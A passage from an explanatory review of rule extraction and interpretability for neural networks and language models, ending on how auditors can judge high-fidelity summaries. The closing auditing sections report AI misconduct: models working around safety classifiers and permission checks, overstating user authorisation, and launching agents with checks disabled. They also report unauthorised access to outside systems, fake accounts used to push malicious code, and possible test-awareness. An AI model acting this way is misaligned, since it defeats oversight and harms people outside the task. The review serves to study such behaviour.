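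Of the 14 people who stated the rule after seeing fully correct explanations, 12 could also predict at least 80% of the system's outputs. For individuals in general, the link between stating the rule and predicting outputs was less reliable. Some people may learn to predict from a pattern they can't put into words, so asking people to state a rule and asking them to predict from it are different tests.

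People may also have to predict a system without its rules in front of them. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), some undergraduates who were thinking aloud as they worked tried to recall a decision tree and remembered the wrong attribute or threshold. A shorter tree should be easier to remember, but length is only part of what matters. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (Popowski et al., 2026) found that people predicted algorithms correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm used a concept they already had, the concept was compact enough to form a single idea, and they applied it in the same way as the algorithm. Accuracy was 54% for other algorithms. Failing just one condition usually brought accuracy close to the baseline, so a compact algorithm built on an unfamiliar concept was still hard to predict.

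### Finding errors

There is much less evidence on whether short rules help people find a network's mistakes. Lage and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a model had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Researchers who inspected the model realised this was because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. But Lage and colleagues left testing whether people can find such errors to later work.

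In the study by Piltaver and colleagues, the task closest to searching for errors was to look through a tree for an unusual property of a class, such as birds that don't fly. People answered 72.8% of these questions correctly (89% for experts and 64% for students), compared with 97.6% when they only had to classify an animal. The number of leaves mattered more here than in the other tasks, because readers had to scan the whole tree instead of following one path. This suggests that size matters more to someone searching for errors than to someone checking one decision. However, people were looking for unusual animals rather than model errors, and the largest tree had only 11 leaves.

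Short descriptions can also hide mistakes by failing to reproduce them, as Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules did.

Readers may also infer too much from an explanation that is easy to follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people accurate explanations of simple models. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one about something it did not cover. They found rankings of how much each input mattered and pictures of the decision boundary easiest to understand, but also misread them the most. Those who misread them tended to be overconfident.

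Xuan and colleagues didn't test extracted rules, but a reader of a short rule set might make the same mistake by assuming that any input the rules leave out has no effect on the network. That assumption would have been wrong for one of the networks in DeepRED's tests.

### Believing the rules

People don't reliably find short rules more convincing. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, medical experts in a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations that listed the evidence from every attribute for and against a conclusion.

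In 2011, Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked students to compare pairs of trees and rule sets. The students judged larger models more understandable for a data set about labour agreements and smaller ones more understandable for a data set about prescribing contact lenses. The researchers attributed this difference to the students knowing something about work but little about lenses, which made extra conditions informative in the first case and confusing in the second. The study recorded the students' opinions but did not test whether they could use the models.

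Fürnkranz and colleagues tested belief more directly by asking people online which of two rules was more plausible. Each pair had a short rule and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, about edible mushrooms, the short rule required only a certain smell, while the long one required broad gills, a smooth stalk, one ring and brown spores.

They collected 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules and measured the link between length and plausibility with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. People found longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (0.37) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). They showed no clear preference between longer and shorter rules about traffic accidents (0.05) or films (−0.01).

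Some of this preference came from misreading the word "and". In ordinary speech, "friends and colleagues" can mean people who are either, so an added condition may seem to widen a rule when it narrows it. The researchers repeated the experiment with people who had passed questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but only weakened for mushrooms (0.28), so the misunderstanding can't fully explain it.

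In another experiment, people saw how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered. They found rules more plausible when the rules were right more often (0.24), but covering more films made no significant difference (−0.08). Adding conditions to an extracted rule usually makes it fit better but cover fewer cases, so readers may be too impressed by a long rule that is always right about a handful of examples.

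A study of which explanations people like therefore can't replace a study of which ones they can use. These findings don't show that people were wrong to prefer longer rules, or that they understood the longer rules better.

### Terms that mean nothing to the reader

Counting terms also leaves out what they refer to, which matters most for rules about hidden units. A reader who knows the activations of units h7 and h12 can apply the rule "IF h7 > 0.4 and h12 ≤ 0.1 THEN class 1" in seconds, but can't judge whether it is sensible without knowing what the units respond to. The people reading the model noticed the error about asthma because they knew what asthma was.

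So meaning matters less for working out one decision than for finding errors or deciding what to believe. Lage and colleagues isolated the effect of complexity well by using aliens, but this also means we can learn very little from their timings about rules whose terms draw on a reader's own knowledge.

Piltaver and colleagues compared trees that had meaningful names with trees that had meaningless ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, people's average preference was 1.54 for the meaningful names and 1.92 for a tree with four leaves over one with ten. By this measure, meaningful names mattered almost as much as having six fewer leaves. Each figure comes from a single question, so the comparison is rough.

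Rules about hidden units can be translated into conditions on the inputs, but a fair count of the rules would then have to include the translation, the step at which DeepRED's rules multiplied. Naming each unit instead keeps the rules short but requires a claim about what the unit does, which may be wrong.

A rule can use familiar inputs and still be a poor explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe rules for predicting whether a city has a high quality of life. People rated "many events take place" as a good rule, but gave a low rating to one that required at least one record to have been made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules are easy to apply, but it isn't obvious why the second rule's conditions would make life in a city good.

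### Counting conditions in an m-of-n rule

An m-of-n rule saves space but takes more work to apply. A reader can reject a plain rule at the first condition that fails. To apply 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, x4, x5}, the reader must keep count until three conditions have held or three have failed. If each input is equally likely to be on or off, this takes 4.1 checks on average, compared with 1.75 for a plain rule with three terms.

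However, that comparison is unfair to the m-of-n rule, because the rule replaces ten plain ones. If only x1 and x2 are on, someone who works through the ten rules in order makes 22 checks before finding that none applies, while someone using the m-of-n rule makes five. The m-of-n rule is therefore harder to apply than any one of the plain rules but much easier than the whole set. TREPAN's symbol counts reflect how much a person has to read, but not the work of tallying which conditions are met.

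An m-of-n rule is equivalent to a points system in which each condition scores one point. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) compares four ways of writing models for loan decisions and fraud detection, including points systems. With each form, people correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of answers, but this task didn't require them to add up a total, which is the step that makes m-of-n rules harder. AI researchers preferred a points system in 72% of assessments, while finance and risk staff did so in 29% and usually preferred a "directional" rule. The best rule language may therefore depend on who will read the rules.

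Weighted sums take even more effort to work out. In *Rules or Weights?*, students who had to judge whether a sum was positive or negative concentrated on the largest contributions and used rough arithmetic. This usually gives the right answer when the total is far from the threshold, but it can fail when the total is close. For example, a rule from Towell and Shavlik adds 5.1 for each true condition in one group and fires when the total is above 10. Two true conditions give 10.2, so the rule fires, but a reader who rounds 5.1 to 5 gets 10 and concludes that it doesn't.

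### Why researchers still count

Size remains a useful measure despite these problems. It is easy to compute, two researchers will get the same number, and they can use it to compare methods tested years apart. Extraction methods such as CGXplain can also penalise size while they search for rules, which they could not do if people had to judge every candidate. Even a small experiment with people is expensive, as Lage and colleagues found when they had to exclude more than half of their recruits.

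Size also predicts people's opinions of difficulty well when the models have the same form. Across 11 trees, Piltaver and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the number of leaves and how difficult people thought the tree was to understand. They also proposed two measures that account for leaf depth, but neither had a higher correlation than the number of leaves.

The measure is much less reliable for comparing different forms, such as trees and rules. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (2024) uses the total number of conditions as a proxy for the reader's mental workload, and counts every path through a decision tree as a separate rule. By that count, the exact tree for the five-input unit has 20 rules with 90 conditions, three times as many conditions as the ten plain rules. But someone using the tree follows only one path, and the students in Allahyari and Lavesson's study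 found trees more understandable than rules.

The experiments also covered a narrow range of sizes. Piltaver and colleagues' trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and Lage and colleagues' tests of length used 2 to 10 lines. CGXplain's seven rules for the MAGIC data are obviously easier to read than ECLAIRE's 392. The experiments give much less reason to think that CGXplain's five-rule version is easier than its seven-rule version, particularly if the two extra rules use terms the reader already knows.

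## How far do short symbolic descriptions of language models go?

The networks described so far mostly take a fixed list of inputs, such as a patient's measurements, and output one of a few classes. Language models take text of any length, and general-purpose ones also generate it. A language model that only outputs a label, such as a spam filter, most resembles the older networks and is the easiest to describe with rules.

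### J-Miner: rules over words read from hidden states

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, extracted rules from classifiers of this kind. (The lead author of the OpenAI work on weight-sparse transformers is also called Gao, but the two groups are different.) They trained copies of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, on six yes/no tasks: recognising spam messages, positive sentiment in short texts, positive film reviews, formal sentences, toxic comments and sarcastic headlines.

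A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it has a list of activations for each token, called a hidden state. J-Miner turns these states into a rule as follows:

1. Take the hidden state of every token in the message, from layer 14 to the last layer, layer 23.
2. Convert each state into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The conversion, called the Jacobian lens, uses an estimate of how a change at that layer affects the final layer on average, followed by the model's own output step.
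3. Keep the three words with the highest scores for each state. Each word becomes a yes/no variable, which is on if the word makes the top three for any token at any of these layers.
4. Remove words that would give away the answer, such as "spam", and words that are on in fewer than 3% of the examples.
5. Rank the remaining words by how much more often they are on when the classifier gives one answer than when it gives the other.
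6. Take the top 16 words and fit a rule that predicts the classifier's answers from them.

Ranking variables by gap also ranks them by how well a rule that uses only one of them can match the classifier. Suppose "hate" is on in 70% of the comments that the classifier calls toxic and 20% of the others, a gap of 0.5. A rule that outputs "toxic" exactly when "hate" is on then matches the classifier on 70% of the first group and 80% of the second, an average of 75%. In general, the best rule that uses a single variable averages 1/2 plus half the gap.

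The final rule is either a Boolean rule or a scorecard. A Boolean rule combines at most five conditions with "and" and "or". A scorecard adds a constant to the weights of the variables that are on, and outputs yes if the total is above zero.

For the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables that are on include "bad", "worse" and "amazing". The last two words don't appear in the text, and "amazing" comes from the hidden states for "soooo". In the scorecard, "bad" and "worse" outweigh "amazing", so the answer is negative. The Boolean rule gives the same answer because a text can be positive only if "bad" and "worse" are off.

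The table gives the fidelity of these rules on new texts. The last column is for scorecards that use 16 words from the text instead of the hidden states.

| Task | 1 variable | Boolean rule, up to 5 conditions | 16 variables | 64 variables | 16 words from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 92.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 87.3% | 62.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 96.5% | 78.7% |
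| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 91.8% | 69.8% |
| Toxicity | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 61.0% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 82.8% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 91.3% | 71.7% |

Going from one variable to 16 raises average fidelity by 12.1 points, while going from 16 to 64 adds only 2.5. A single variable is nearly enough for spam, but fidelity for sarcasm is still rising at 64. With 16 variables, fidelity was similar for larger and differently built models, ranging from 77% to 95% across 24 combinations of task and classifier. It was much lower on a three-way hate speech task, where the scorecard's 66.0% was hardly better than the 65.3% from words in the text.

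Gao and colleagues also proved that some rules could not be shorter, which most work on rule extraction does not do. Finding the fewest variables that reach a given fidelity is NP-hard in general, but trying every single variable and every pair is feasible. For formality, no scorecard with one or two variables reaches 90% fidelity on the examples used to build the rules, but one with three does. The minimum is one variable for spam, two for toxicity, and more than two for the other three tasks. These limits hold only for scorecards over this list of words, so a different way of reading the hidden states might need fewer variables.

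The variable names are easy to misread. When a variable is on, its word appears in the text only about 10% of the time. Scorecards restricted to those literal appearances had an average fidelity of 63.3%, while scorecards restricted to the other cases averaged 88.6%, almost the same as the full version. So "hate" in a rule refers to a state inside the network, which usually occurs without the word in the text. "Not bad" means only that "bad" was never in the top three.

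To test whether the variables identify text that affects the classifier's decisions, the researchers found the variable that contributed most to each decision and deleted the words it came from. In one comment, the variable "hate" came from "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them changed the classifier's answer from toxic to non-toxic. Across the six tasks, these deletions moved the classifier in the direction the rule predicted 61% of the time, compared with 48% for random deletions of the same length. This is evidence that the rules pick out relevant words, but the predictions were still wrong about 40% of the time.

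### Do the rules describe the classifier or the task?

The six classifiers were right 92% of the time on average, so a good rule for the task would often agree with them even if it captured nothing specific to them. Agreement on the 281 test examples that the classifiers got wrong is more informative. The scorecards gave the same wrong answer as the classifier on 186 of these (66.2%). The published figures imply that the scorecards agreed with the classifiers on about 90% of the examples that the classifiers got right.

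Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 variables for each task but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. Average fidelity fell only from 88.8% to 88.7%. The refitted scorecards reproduced 179 of the classifier's 281 errors (63.7%), only seven fewer than the scorecards fitted to its answers.

There are two possible reasons why the refitted rules still repeat so many errors. The variables come from the classifier's own hidden states, so if the classifier mistakes a sarcastic compliment for praise, the words that J-Miner reads from those states may reflect the same mistake. Or the examples may be hard or wrongly labelled, so that any reasonable rule would tend to give the same wrong answer. Rules based on words in the text repeated only 50.9% of the errors, which favours the first explanation, but those rules were also much worse overall. A fairer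 comparison would use variables from a different classifier of equal accuracy.

In another experiment, they trained a small text-reading network to predict the 16 variables directly from the text and fed its predictions into the unchanged scorecard. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, and to 93.3% when the small network also learned from the classifier's answers during training. Yet the second version predicted the variables less well than the first, and it got all 16 right on only 17.1% of the examples. It matched the classifier's answers better by departing further from the classifier's internal evidence, so choosing by fidelity alone would favor the version that reveals less about what happens inside the network.

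### Circuit tracing

A general language model has no short list of possible answers, so a rule of the form "IF these words are on THEN toxic" can describe only one narrow part of what it does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) instead built readable substitutes for much of a small 18-layer model and much of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models at the time.

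Transformers alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of all the MLPs using "features". A feature is a unit that is usually off and, ideally, responds to one recognisable thing, such as a mention of Copenhagen. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

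Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had ten million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The replacement model built from it predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens.

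#### Matching one prompt exactly

Half is too low for the replacement model to explain the original by itself, so Ameisen and colleagues adjust it separately for each prompt. They record the original model's attention pattern (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and hold it fixed. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output exactly. The adjusted model then gives the same output as the original.

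It does so only for that prompt, because the error terms depend on the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes of a similar method. The exact match is also no evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would force a match even if the features were random. The features should be judged by how much of the computation they account for and how much they leave to the error terms.

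The adjusted model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are tokens, active features, error terms and possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node adds to another. In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features that promote the word's first letter, then through features that promote "DAG".

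#### Smaller graphs explain less

The full graphs can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune them. They measure what is left with a completeness score, which is the share of the input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens instead of error terms. Pruned nodes count as error. For another acronym prompt, they give the score at four sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
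|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This looks much like the older curves of fidelity against size. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to completeness, while the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. But completeness measures how much of the calculation the graph accounts for on one prompt, while fidelity would measure how often the graph gives the right answer on others.

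A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only explanations that run from the prompt to the output without passing through error terms. On one prompt, a graph built with the cross-layer method had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Newer transcoders have improved completeness more than the replacement score. In November 2026, *Cross-Layer TopK* reported an average completeness of 0.90 and an average replacement score of 0.62 over 100 prompts, with 360 features active for each token. The two sets of figures come from different prompts, so they are only roughly comparable.

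#### Testing the graphs against the original model

A graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by switching features off and comparing the effects with those the graphs predicted. The predicted and actual effects of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. DeepRED had the same difficulty when it chained approximations from layer to layer.

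The method can't fully explain the model's output on some prompts. One prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention of the name. It doesn't show that the model attended to that mention because it also followed "Aunt", since this step happens in the attention pattern, which the method holds fixed. The model also refused a request for malware that used scrambled spelling, but the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

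Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They often group related features by hand to make the graph readable, and they acknowledge that this probably loses information.

### Rules for attention

Since circuit tracing leaves attention unexplained, it is useful that another group has written rules for exactly that part. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and linked their work to the rule extraction of the 1990s. They described when features in the output of an attention layer become active, using three kinds of rule:

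- A skip-gram rule looks for a pair of tokens with any text in between. For example, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".
- An absence rule gives an exception. If the city is Montreal, the pair suppresses "English".
- A counting rule depends on how often something appears, not just whether it appears.

The researchers find skip-gram rules for a feature by calculating two scores from the model's weights. The first is how strongly an earlier token would activate the feature if the model attended to it, and the second is how strongly the current token makes the model attend to that earlier token. They take the 100 best candidates for the earlier token and the 100 best partners for each, then keep the most important of these 10,000 pairs. The pair "If" and "then" explains most of the activity of one feature in the first layer.

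A majority of features could be described well with around 100 skip-gram rules each. Features in later layers needed more rules, and the rules still matched them less well. The test was also fairly easy, because it compared passages where a feature was most active with passages where it was completely off. Weak activations are probably harder to predict.

Absence rules arise because a token's attention weights over earlier tokens always sum to 1, so a distracting token can reduce the weight on the token that would have activated the feature. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address, which a skip-gram rule describes as "://" followed by "com". If "twitter" also appears, the feature becomes less active. Someone who inspected only the passages that activate this feature would probably miss the exception.

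Friedman and colleagues found possible distractors for many features, but their paper gives the share as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places. The distractor appeared in only 5% to 25% of the passages that matched the main pattern, so a rule that omits it can still have high fidelity on ordinary text.

They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature that is more active when "games" appears several times. Rules that only check whether a word is present express counting badly, for the same reason that plain rules express m-of-n conditions badly.

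The rules describe individual features, and combining them would multiply their number, as happened in DeepRED. Rules for the first layer refer directly to tokens, while rules for later layers refer to features of the layer before, which need rules of their own. The researchers expected descriptions of later layers to grow in this way, even without counting the MLPs, which their rules leave out.

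### Transformers that convert into programs

Another option is to train a transformer that can be turned into a program without approximation, as Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen did in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). An ordinary transformer mixes many kinds of information in each hidden state. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), they prevented this by giving each variable, such as a token or its position, a separate slot, and training selects from a discrete set of weights. The trained network then converts directly into human-readable code.

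The conversion is exact, so it loses no fidelity, but training these networks was difficult with longer inputs and often failed to find compact solutions. The researchers also questioned how readable the programs would be on harder tasks, where the code can become a collection of individually sensible functions that don't form an understandable method. *Weights to Code* (2026) continues this approach with another purpose-built network, the Discrete Transformer.

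Like the explanations of pruned and weight-sparse networks, the program describes a network built to be readable, not an ordinary transformer trained for the same task.

### Simplified models on new data

The methods for ordinary transformers all replace something complicated with a simpler version and check that the two match on a sample of text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a match holds on different text in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

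They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets correctly, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To choose the next closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers then simplified how the second attention layer does this, in three ways:

- They reduced the numbers it uses to compare tokens to a few dimensions.
- They grouped those numbers into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster, a technique that researchers have long used to extract rules from recurrent networks.
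- They made each token attend only to the single earlier token with the highest score.

A simplified version with only four dimensions almost always gave the same answer as the original on new sequences whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training. On unseen patterns, the simplified version often gave a different answer, while the original was still nearly perfect. A researcher who had studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handled unseen patterns.

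The third simplification made the opposite error. It matched the original well even on new patterns, but not on sequences nested more than ten deep. The original was only about 75% accurate on those sequences, and the simplification was slightly more accurate. So a simplification can match the original on one kind of unfamiliar data but not on another, and it can make a network look either less or more capable than it is.

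Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions keep the strongest patterns, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, and lose finer ones. The strong patterns are enough for familiar sequences, but the network needs the finer ones for unfamiliar sequences. Using a wider range of data when simplifying might help, though the simplified versions could still lose patterns that are too weak.

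The researchers found a similar problem in larger transformers trained to predict Java code one character at a time. Versions with one simplified attention component matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code, which the network has to copy exactly. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and 61% for an unfamiliar language. Deeper nesting in Java had no noticeable effect, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next.

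These experiments changed one component at a time in small models. Simplifying a whole network could cause larger differences, and nobody can list all the kinds of text that a general language model will process.

### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

A proof that covers every possible input would avoid the problem of unfamiliar data. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use an explanation of a transformer to shorten such a proof. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

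The networks all work in roughly the same way. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whichever number they attend to. Each increase of one multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually receives most of it.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by running it on all of them. The researchers used their understanding of the network to find proofs that need less computation. In this kind of network, correct answers on certain inputs with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on the rest, so one proof checks only those inputs. Their number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so the researchers call this the cubic proof. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs examine parts of the network separately and assume that the parts combine in the worst possible way.

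| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder bounds | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is only 4.6 points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. In the last row, a better argument of about the same length doubled the guarantee, so length doesn't fully determine it.

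The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they have to allow for combinations of values that never occur, which is also why Thrun's interval analysis could miss true rules. Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case allowances build up quickly when a proof approximates several parts of the network at once, and can make the guarantee useless even if the real errors are tiny. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors in a network don't add up.

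*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also compares networks using proofs of the same type. The proofs tended to give stronger guarantees for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation, so the paper presents such proofs as a way to score explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

The trade-off here differs somewhat from the one between fidelity and the size of a rule set. "Output the largest number" is a very short rule, and it agrees with these networks on 99.9% of inputs, because that is how often they are right. But proving that the network follows the rule takes a lot of computation. Testing a random sample of a few thousand inputs would take very little and give a good estimate of the agreement, but without certainty.

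### Generated text and unlimited inputs

The older trade-off between fidelity and comprehensibility also appears in the pruned graphs, where fewer nodes leave more unexplained, and in the attention rules, where later layers need longer lists. The comparison is weaker for models that write text, because the definition of fidelity doesn't fit them well.

A classifier gives one answer to each input, but a language model produces a series of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a stand-in picks the same token as the original 99% of the time, independently at each step. It would produce the same 100-token answer only about 37% of the time. After the first difference, the two models have different inputs, so their agreement on the original's text may not predict how closely they match from then on. Bewley described the same problem for networks that control vehicles.

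Requiring identical text would also be too strict, since two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. But with a looser standard, someone has to decide which differences matter, a decision that rules for a spam filter don't require. Changing one word may be harmless in a summary but serious in a medical dose.

A general language model also has no obvious distribution of inputs on which to measure fidelity. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens. Researchers can sample from web pages or past conversations, but people keep using these models in new ways.

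The size of a description is also hard to measure. The number of rules in a decision list measures the list's entire description of a network, but a graph with 55 nodes covers only one prompt. The next prompt needs another graph, drawn from the same millions of features. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for descriptions that would hold across prompts by examining the connections between features directly, but they found most of these connections hard to understand.

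They had much more success when they limited the inputs to the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the connections then made sense. Some features respond to a pair of final digits, such as 6 and 9, and promote answers that end in 5, while others estimate the rough size of the total. With a complete list of inputs, the researchers could check exactly when each feature was active. They found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on examples from ordinary text. For example, they had at first thought the "6 and 9" feature responded to any sum ending in 5. Even for this task, the smaller model had 2,931 prominent features.

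## What can an auditor conclude from a rule set that mostly agrees with the network?

Auditors have to judge networks that other people built. They might be regulators, hospitals considering a diagnostic program, or outside groups checking a language model for safety. Suppose an auditor receives a symbolic summary of a network, meaning a rule set, tree or program offered as a short description of what the network does, with a reported fidelity of 99%. That figure is an average over test inputs, and many of the behaviors auditors worry about are too rare to affect it noticeably.

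### Rare behaviour

A network might assess loan applications sensibly, except that it approves any application with one odd combination of details, which occurs in one application in 10,000. A rule set that describes the sensible behaviour perfectly but omits the exception would have a fidelity of at least 99.99%.

The auditor could look for the exception by testing the network on random applications. Each test misses it with probability 0.9999, so n independent tests all miss it with probability 0.9999ⁿ. Bringing that below 5% takes

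n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956 tests.

In general, an auditor needs about 3/p tests for a behaviour that affects a share p of inputs.

| Share of inputs affected | Random tests for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A test of 1,000 applications, which is larger than many test sets in the rule extraction literature, has less than a 10% chance of including the exception. Clean results are still evidence against such an exception. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, 1,000 clean tests reduce this only to 47.5%, but 30,000 reduce it to just under 5%.

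The auditor also has to recognise the exception when it turns up, and a very faithful summary helps by leaving fewer unexplained cases to check by hand. If the summary's fidelity is 95%, 30,000 tests will produce about 1,500 disagreements with the network, of which about three involve the exception. At 99.9% fidelity, those three are among only about 30 disagreements.

Language models provide real examples of behaviour this rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Together, these behaviours appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, so a summary stating that the model never does such things would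 have matched its behaviour in more than 99.99% of those completions.

Finding such cases afterwards can require a very large search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass flagged, and found the same four incidents but no others as serious. All four had occurred in cybersecurity tests built by one partner, so knowing where to look would have made the search much smaller.

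### When most cases get the same answer

High fidelity also means little when the network nearly always gives the same answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested ECLAIRE on a tumour-type task in which 91.3% of the 1,695 patients have the more common type. Every extraction method had a fidelity of 89.3% or 89.4% on this task. The natural baseline for comparison is a rule that predicts the more common type for every patient.

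The published accuracy of the network, 91.2%, limits how well that constant answer could do. Let t be the percentage of all patients whom the network correctly identifies as having the rare type. The rare type makes up 8.7% of patients, so the network misses 8.7 − t. It is wrong about 8.8% in total, so it must wrongly assign the rare type to t + 0.1. It therefore names the rare type for 2t + 0.1 per cent of patients, and the constant answer has a fidelity of

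99.9 − 2t per cent.

Always giving the common answer would match the network in anywhere from 82.5% of cases, if the network recognises every rare case, to 99.9%, if it recognises none. This constant answer matches the network more often than any of the extracted rule sets does if the network recognises fewer than about 60% of the rare cases. The published figures don't show whether it does.

An auditor can correct for this by calculating how much agreement would occur by chance. If the network and the rules each assigned the rare type to 8.7% of patients, independently of each other, they would agree on 84.1% of patients. A fidelity of 89.4% would then be only a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

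If the network and the rules each named the rare type for 8.7% of patients, their disagreement on 10.6% of patients would split evenly, with the network alone naming the rare type for 5.3% and the rules alone for another 5.3%. The rules would then miss about 61% of the cases in which the network names the rare type, despite their fidelity of 89.4%. The true share could be higher or lower, so an auditor who cares about the rare type needs a separate fidelity figure for those cases. That figure would be imprecise, because only about 147 patients have the rare type, or about 30 in each of the five test sets.

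### Inputs in the test and inputs in use

Even a precise fidelity figure applies only to the distribution of inputs in the test. An auditor can carry it over to another distribution if no kind of input is much more common there. If every input is at most w times as likely in use as in the test, then

disagreement in use ≤ w × disagreement in the test.

Suppose the loan network's odd combination becomes 100 times more common because applicants start using a new form. A summary that disagreed with the network on 0.01% of test cases could then disagree on 1% of real ones. For a summary with 99% fidelity, the same change raises the upper limit on disagreement to 100%, so the test no longer guarantees any agreement. The test also gives no guarantee if some real inputs could never have appeared in it, and people trying to make a system fail will look for such inputs.

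A language model's behaviour can depend strongly on its setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns tests of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the internet deliberately available and the usual cyber safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during this testing the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

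This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.01% for Mythos 5.1, because the models, tasks and definitions differ. But an auditor who saw only an average over ordinary conversations would not have expected a failure rate of one in five.

A model can also detect differences between a test and ordinary use. XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The models may have improved through training, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test results, but they lead to different predictions about how the models will behave outside tests.

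### The same answers for different reasons

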